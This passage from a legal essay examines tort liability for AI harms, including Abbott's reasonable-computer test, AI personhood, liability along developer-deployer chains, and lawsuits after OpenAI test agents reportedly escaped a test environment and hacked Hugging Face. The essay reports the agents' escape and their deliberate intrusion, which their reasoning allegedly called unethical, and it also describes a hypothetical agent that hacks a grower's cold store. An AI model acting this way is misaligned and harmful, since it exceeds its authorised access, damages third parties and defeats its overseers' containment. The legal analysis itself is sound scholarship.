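Goldberg and Zipursky accept that a clumsy driver doing his best may commit a tort, so they can't dismiss the idea out of hand. But most people can meet the standard that the clumsy driver misses, while nobody can meet one that depends on a computer's reaction time. Abbott concedes that his standard would make people "essentially strictly liable" for the accidents they cause. A duty that no human driver could reliably perform looks more like a charge for driving than a duty to the child.

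It would be more natural to say that the driver wronged the child by choosing to drive when she could have used a safer car. Abbott considers and rejects this version. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on ice, and a careful driver skids on black ice. He thinks a court would have to hold her liable for not using a machine that was more likely to crash there. But the ordinary rule that carelessness must cause the injury already prevents liability in most such cases. If the computer would have skidded too, her decision to drive made no difference. The version Abbott rejects therefore seems better than the one he adopts, at least for a theory that requires a wrong.

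### Whose duty did the crane breach?

Abbott's argument is about the total number of accidents, which is not what a victim complains about. He imagines self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers but are worse at avoiding white cars, and he would still give their manufacturer the benefit of the negligence test after a collision with a white car. The white car's owner might reasonably object that the safety of everybody else's car does not answer her complaint.

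But the average determines only which test the court uses. If the machine hits her by driving in a way that would be careless in a person, she wins no matter how good the fleet's record is. Abbott explains this in terms Goldberg and Zipursky might use, writing that accident victims "have a right to demand careful conduct" however well the supplier designed the machine.

But under his scheme she has nobody to demand it from. A computer owes no duties and owns nothing, and Abbott says the threat of liability would not influence it. The supplier pays even though the court has not found that it did anything wrong. Abbott briefly considers making the owner pay instead, as an employer pays for an employee, but he thinks manufacturers are better placed to make the machines safer and that owners will often be the victims. Whether the supplier or the owner pays, he faces the same problem as Huberman.

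Civil recourse theorists could keep most of Abbott's test by treating it as a definition of a defect. The supplier would owe people a duty not to injure them by selling a machine that acts less carefully than a person in its place would. The dropped frame would then be evidence that the supplier had breached its own duty, and the theorists would not need to call the crane a wrongdoer.

### Making the machine a defendant

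Abbott's scheme works without legal personhood because the supplier always pays. Other proposals would let the victim sue the machine itself. The law can allow this without giving machines rights, though the two ideas are easily confused. In admiralty law, for example, someone with a claim arising from a collision can often sue the ship, and the court can have it seized and sold, even though the ship has no right to vote or own property. Whether an AI system is conscious may affect what rights it deserves, but it has little bearing on whether a victim should be able to sue it.

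In February 2017 the European Parliament, mainly with lawsuits in mind, asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a new legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

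*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows why critics worry. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay him the difference. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

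If the chatbot had been a legal person with no money, and the only one liable, Moffatt would have won a worthless judgment. The danger comes from combining personhood with a rule that the company is not liable for what its machine does. Personhood alone would not create this danger, because a human clerk at an airline desk is also a legal person, and the airline usually has to pay when the clerk carelessly misleads a customer.

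### Thinly funded AI entities

The current defence of personhood relies on incentives. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some scholars think AI agents may need corporate-style personhood to encourage productive and safe behaviour. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, for example, have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring tort claims, partly because a system that can gain from trading with people has less reason to fight them. A system with property also has something to lose in court. The post takes no firm position, and it also notes the worry that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources and power.

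Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines who would bear the losses. His November 2026 paper, whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduces in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, treats personhood as a grant of limited liability, so a victim can collect only from what the entity itself owns. Companies already have this protection, but AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a firm runs a thousand delivery robots and gives each its own legal entity with $10,000. If one robot causes a $2 million injury, the victim can collect $10,000 but cannot reach the $9.99 million held by the other 999 entities. Requiring each entity to hold some minimum capital does not help much, because the owner can keep dividing the business.

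Many of these entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent and good years can pay for bad ones, and a shared defect removes that protection. A shared defect also makes the developer the party best able to prevent the harm, yet Zucca finds that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Even a strict capital rule might not change their behaviour. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of possible years, but such a rule gives almost no reward for preventing failures expected less than once in 200 years.

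Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together the liabilities of all entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to cover that liability. These conditions seem right, but once the victim can reach the owner's other assets and the developer's capital, she gains very little from the robot also being a legal person she can sue.

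### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law excluding artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code (Public Chapter 781, as listed by FastDemocracy). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) records no action after the bill reached the Senate's calendar in April. Ohio's bill has not passed either, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, gives it little chance of passing in 2026. A Kentucky legislator announced another proposal in September.

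The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of a person, and forbids government bodies from granting artificial intelligence that status or recognising it. A Utah court therefore can't treat an AI system as a defendant or a property owner. The same section covers land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued to overturn it in January 2025, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

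Some sponsors have religious reasons, but others have the Air Canada problem in mind. Oklahoma's sponsor said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The bans prevent the crudest version of that, but a company can still set up an ordinary subsidiary with almost no money to operate the agents, because the subsidiary is already a legal person. The Effective Altruism Forum post also questions whether the bans will make companies more accountable, and points out that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one injury.

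### Agents that nobody owns

Legal personhood is most attractive when there is no company to sue. An AI agent might earn money online, keep it in a cryptocurrency account, rent its own servers and mistakenly empty a stranger's bank account. If nobody can find out who launched the agent, the stranger might at least want a judgment against it and its money.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a way of classifying AI systems that takes such agents into account. It borrows from medieval English animal law and sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

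| | Someone is accountable | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranians", such as a city's chatbot for business owners | "Foxes", such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | "Pit bulls", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolves", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

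The framework usefully shows that most AI systems have an owner, so their victims do not need a new kind of defendant. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which Farrar gives as one version of the wolf scenario, involved agents from a known company, OpenAI. The medieval comparison does not favour personhood for wolves either, because people in England at the time killed wolves and did not take them to court. Shutting down a dangerous agent is likewise more urgent than suing it.

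The stranger still wants his money back, but the agent may not need to be a legal person for him to get it. A legislature could let him claim against the agent's account directly, as others claim against a ship. In either case he has to find the account and get control of it, which is difficult if only the agent holds the password. He may also have trouble identifying which agent to sue. Weinstock describes agents that divide a task among thousands of subagents, and Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against AI personhood by citing the swarm-like nature of frontier systems. An agent that can copy itself could leave its debts with one copy and carry on as another.

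Many agents that seem ownerless will have been launched by someone who has not been found. Giving the agent legal personhood does not help find whoever launched it, and if the victim can collect from the agent, there is less reason to keep looking.

### Recourse or payment

Suppose, though, that a victim sues an AI person with plenty of money and wins. Goldberg and Zipursky can't easily deny that this is recourse by saying that a machine can't really do wrong. They think a valid legal rule is enough to create a duty, so a legislature could presumably impose duties on AI agents. People already routinely sue corporations, which also have no feelings of their own.

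A corporation, however, acts through people. A court can make its managers hand over documents and explain their decisions under oath, and its shareholders lose money if it loses the case. An AI agent can also produce an explanation, but researchers can't yet reliably tell whether it matches what caused the act. Abbott's claim that liability would not influence a computer is less secure than it was in 2018, since an agent with the goal of making money might well change its behaviour to avoid paying damages. That would achieve some of what deterrence theorists want, but it would not show that the agent recognised any duty to the victim, though some companies may also do little more than respond to the threat of damages.

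For the agents that exist in 2026, legal personhood would probably not give victims recourse against a wrongdoer, because the money would come from the deployer. If a deployer puts a reserve into an AI entity and the victim collects from it, the money is much like an insurance payment, and the people who decided to release the agent never have to defend that decision. When the tribunal awarded Moffatt 650 dollars, it also found that Air Canada had been careless towards him. If the same sum had come from an account in the chatbot's name, the case would not have addressed the airline's conduct.

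## Finding the wrongdoer among developers, deployers and users

Most AI agents are developed or deployed by a company, and many by several. Suppose a florist asks an online purchasing service to find cheaper roses. The service runs an agent licensed from another firm, which built it by adapting a large developer's model. While looking for prices, the agent breaks into a rose grower's computer and switches off the cooling in his cold store, and $40,000 worth of roses spoil. The grower has never dealt with the florist or any of the three companies.

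The victim of an autonomous AI's actions could lose in court because everyone took reasonable care, or because somebody was careless and the victim can't show who. People tend to call both problems a responsibility gap. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company unprompted, which could describe either situation. Courts have more ways to deal with missing evidence than with the absence of any breach.

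AI makes the evidence harder to find. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe companies building on one another's models and data with little documentation. One system's output may become another's training data, so a fault can be very hard to trace to its source. They add that people set up these supply chains and could change them.

### What each party might owe a stranger

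| Party | Duty it might owe the grower | What he would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To train and test the model with reasonable care, and to warn firms that build on it | The developer knew or should have known that the model tended to break into computers, and a fix or a warning would have prevented this break-in |
| Firm that adapts the model | To avoid making the model more dangerous, and to test it again after changing it | The changes weakened a safeguard or created the tendency, and the original model would probably have behaved better |
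| Deployer | To limit what the agent can reach, and to monitor it | The agent had more access than the job needed, or nobody acted on alerts, and ordinary precautions would have stopped it |
| User | To set tasks with reasonable care, and to heed warnings | Her instructions, or something she knew, made a break-in foreseeable |

The florist is probably not liable, because asking for cheaper roses isn't careless. It would be different if she had told the agent to get the grower's private price list by any means. The purchasing service is the most promising defendant. Its records should show what the agent did, and a judge can understand without much expert help that a shopping agent shouldn't access a stranger's computer.

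A claim against the developer needs more technical evidence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours products liability partly because it focuses on the product's defects rather than the developer's practices, which outsiders often can't see. The grower would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. But he would have unusually good evidence of what the developer foresaw, because AI companies have publicly documented the risks of their own technology, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain*. They expect the companies' lawyers to press for less candour as a result, and they also expect claims against businesses that merely use agents.

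If all four took care, the grower has no claim in negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. But if training cannot remove a risk from a model, that is a reason to restrict what the agent can access. The purchasing service could have limited it to reading public websites and placing orders. The grower's case reaches the point where Tilley would call the delegation itself a wrong, and Sie would look to a compensation fund, only if sensible restrictions would also have failed.

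### Sharing liability along the chain

If the grower proves that the adapting firm and the purchasing service were both careless and both contributed to his loss, the traditional rule of joint and several liability lets him collect the whole $40,000 from either. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. The rule protects him if one of them is bankrupt. California keeps it for economic losses but limits each defendant's liability for harms such as pain and suffering to its own share. Civil recourse theorists have little reason to object to the traditional rule, since even a defendant that pays more than its share has wronged him. However, the rule does not help him prove that anyone was careless.

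Courts have occasionally eased the plaintiff's burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the plaintiff's direction and one of them hit him in the eye. The plaintiff could not tell which, so California's Supreme Court made both liable unless one could show that he hadn't done it. The grower could use this rule only if he proved that each company was careless. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is more useful to him. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. Companies in an AI supply chain likewise hold the test results and logs, while the victim has almost no evidence. But the hospital staff were looking after one patient together, and a court might hesitate to extend the rule to companies that have little contact with each other.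 The approach can also make a careful defendant pay because someone else stayed silent.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) includes market share liability, the approach from the DES cases, among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. The grower might need it if the purchasing service switched between several developers' models and kept no record of which one it had used. Even then it would fit rather badly, because the DES makers sold essentially the same drug, whereas some models break rules far more often than others.

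The developer will probably argue that it supplied only a component. In American law, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable just because another firm put it into a dangerous product. A steel mill, for example, is generally not liable for a crane that another firm designed badly. The supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the component into the finished product and that design caused the harm.

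A general-purpose model differs from a raw material like steel because most of what the agent can do comes from the model. If the model breaks into computers when someone gives it an ordinary shopping task, a court could reasonably call it defective. The developer has a much better argument if the adapting firm trained the model to ignore its safeguards. The component rules suit a theory of wrongs because liability under them depends on whose work was substandard. If the danger came from combining two sound parts, the grower can still sue the firm that combined them, since that firm is responsible for the finished agent.

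Vicarious liability also requires that someone committed a wrong. If an engineer at the purchasing service carelessly turned off its monitoring, the engineer wronged the grower and the service is liable for that wrong. However, a developer is not ordinarily vicariously liable for an independent company that licenses its model, and the florist is not vicariously liable for the service. The doctrine also does not cover what the AI agent did, unless courts accept something like Huberman's extension.

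Other proposals do not require the victim to identify the careless party. In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, Chan (2022) proposes treating the physicians, hospitals and manufacturers behind a clinical AI system as one enterprise and holding them strictly liable together. A misdiagnosed patient would not have to show whether the fault lay in the software, the hospital's installation of it or the doctor's reliance on it. If one of them was careless, this resembles the rule that business partners are liable for torts any of them commits in the partnership's business. But if none of them was careless, the patient receives money from people who did not wrong her. A narrower version could require her to show that someone in the group must have breached a duty, without saying who. She could then recover without evidence of which party was at fault, and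 her claim would still rest on a wrong done to her.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, goes further for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would bear the cost of all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault. Logue's case for this rests on three conditions:

1. The companies can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else whom liability would influence.
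2. Consumers have too little reason to avoid dangerous systems, partly because health insurers don't charge more to people who use them.
3. The injuries that remain are separate enough from one another for companies to insure against them.

Losses from AI investment advice fail the last condition because a market crash hits everyone at once. Logue would therefore leave financial advice to existing law, with some stricter duties. For physical injuries, a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay fixed benefits, and victims could no longer bring state tort claims.

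The child in Matthias's robot case would do well financially under this scheme, but he would have no recourse, even if Sony had been careless. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld doubts that people like him would gain overall, because companies pass the cost of liability on through prices and consumers then pay for cover that duplicates insurance they already have. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk where negligence is hard to prove, but thinks the extra insurance could cost people more than the added safety is worth.

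### What OpenAI owed Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, deployed them and set their task, so Hugging Face, unlike the rose grower, can easily name a defendant. It would only have to show that OpenAI breached a duty to it.

Hugging Face is the clearest victim, because the agents entered its computers and obtained confidential information. If the agents copied private data that a user had stored there, she would have a separate complaint, and she might also sue Hugging Face if its security was poor. A user who only lost an afternoon's work because the site was down would be more like Mrs Palsgraf.

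The break-in looks like an intentional tort. If a rival's employee had done it on the rival's orders, Hugging Face could sue the rival for trespass to its computers, at least if the intrusion damaged them or impaired how they worked. California's computer crime statute also lets the owner of a computer or data sue someone who knowingly accesses them without permission and causes a loss.

The difficulty is the word "knowingly". American courts generally treat a person as intending a result if she wants it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but some of the agents appear to have understood what they were doing. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a complaint that alleges, citing an independent investigation, that agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and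 unethical". An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's deliberate trespass in the course of her work, but no comparable settled rule attributes an AI agent's knowledge to its developer.

Hugging Face would therefore need evidence about people at OpenAI. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If this is right, OpenAI had strong reason to think that its containment had failed. That probably falls short of knowing that the agents would attack an outside company, unless internal messages show that somebody expected it.

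Those dates are much better evidence of negligence. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and assumed they could not get out of the test environment. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, objects to describing the attack as the work of an AI agent acting alone, because people decided to switch safeguards off. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). On either account, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have run that test in that environment.

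Even on Cardozo's view in *Palsgraf*, Hugging Face has a good argument that OpenAI owed the duty to it. The danger of letting hacking agents out is that they will hack somebody, and a platform full of AI models and datasets was a likely target for agents trying to cheat on an AI test. OpenAI might reply that it could not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but that seems weak given how likely a target the platform was.

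The kind of loss is a more serious obstacle. *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that software developers have been hard to sue because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its systems or data than if its main losses were staff time and reputation. OpenAI's conduct therefore fits negligence, but Hugging Face suffered the kind of harm that the intentional torts cover better. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* finds a similar mismatch in British criminal law, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits a deliberate intrusion better than the negligent or reckless release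 of a system that intrudes.

If OpenAI's roles had been split among three separate companies, Hugging Face would face the grower's problem too. Each company could give a defence that might be partly right. The developer could say it had warned its customer never to run the model without safeguards. The company running the test could say the warning did not mention escapes, and the client that ordered the test could say it had relied on the other two.

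### Who has sued OpenAI

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI or settled with it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to develop cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The request for records resembles what a plaintiff could demand in a lawsuit, but no court can enforce it. *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that Nvidia is due to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase may make a suit less likely, because OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips.

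Civil recourse theorists can accept this outcome because they leave the decision to the victim. Deterrence theorists have more reason to worry, since OpenAI would escape a damages claim for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its conduct was.

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the Hugging Face break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

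LASST's own injury is that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of doing other work. That may or may not satisfy California's Unfair Competition Law, but it would not satisfy the proper-plaintiff principle, because LASST is complaining on its own behalf about a wrong that OpenAI may have done to Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against rights the whole public shares. The usual example is blocking a highway. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

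Much of the state's evidence would also help Hugging Face. Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of putting growth ahead of safety and says it was one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a danger the whole industry knows about is foreseeable, and courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless.

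However, the state is not suing as Hugging Face's representative. If the state wins, OpenAI will have answered to the public for endangering it, but Hugging Face will still have to bring its own claim to seek damages.

### What recent laws change

LASST relies on AB 316, a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, so it covers every party in the rose grower's case. Defendants may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the agent was the real wrongdoer and the company a bystander.

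AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it creates no new duty, and defendants may dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else in the chain. A developer can argue, for example, that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument. The grower still has to prove that someone breached a duty to him, and which party did so. In Hugging Face's case, AB 316 removes a bad defence but doesn't establish the knowledge that the computer crime statute requires.

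The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does more to address missing evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a firm that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. When several parties are liable, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them.

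A victim must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

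The directive would help Matthias's child considerably. A court deciding whether the robot was defective would have to consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after the sale. Sony could still escape liability if the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect or, in most member states, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive would not help Hugging Face or the grower, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes property they use exclusively for professional purposes.

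A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is responsible for its AI search summaries. Google both develops the AI and publishes the results, so someone falsely accused of fraud in a summary can easily identify whom to sue. She still has to show that the summary violated one of her rights.
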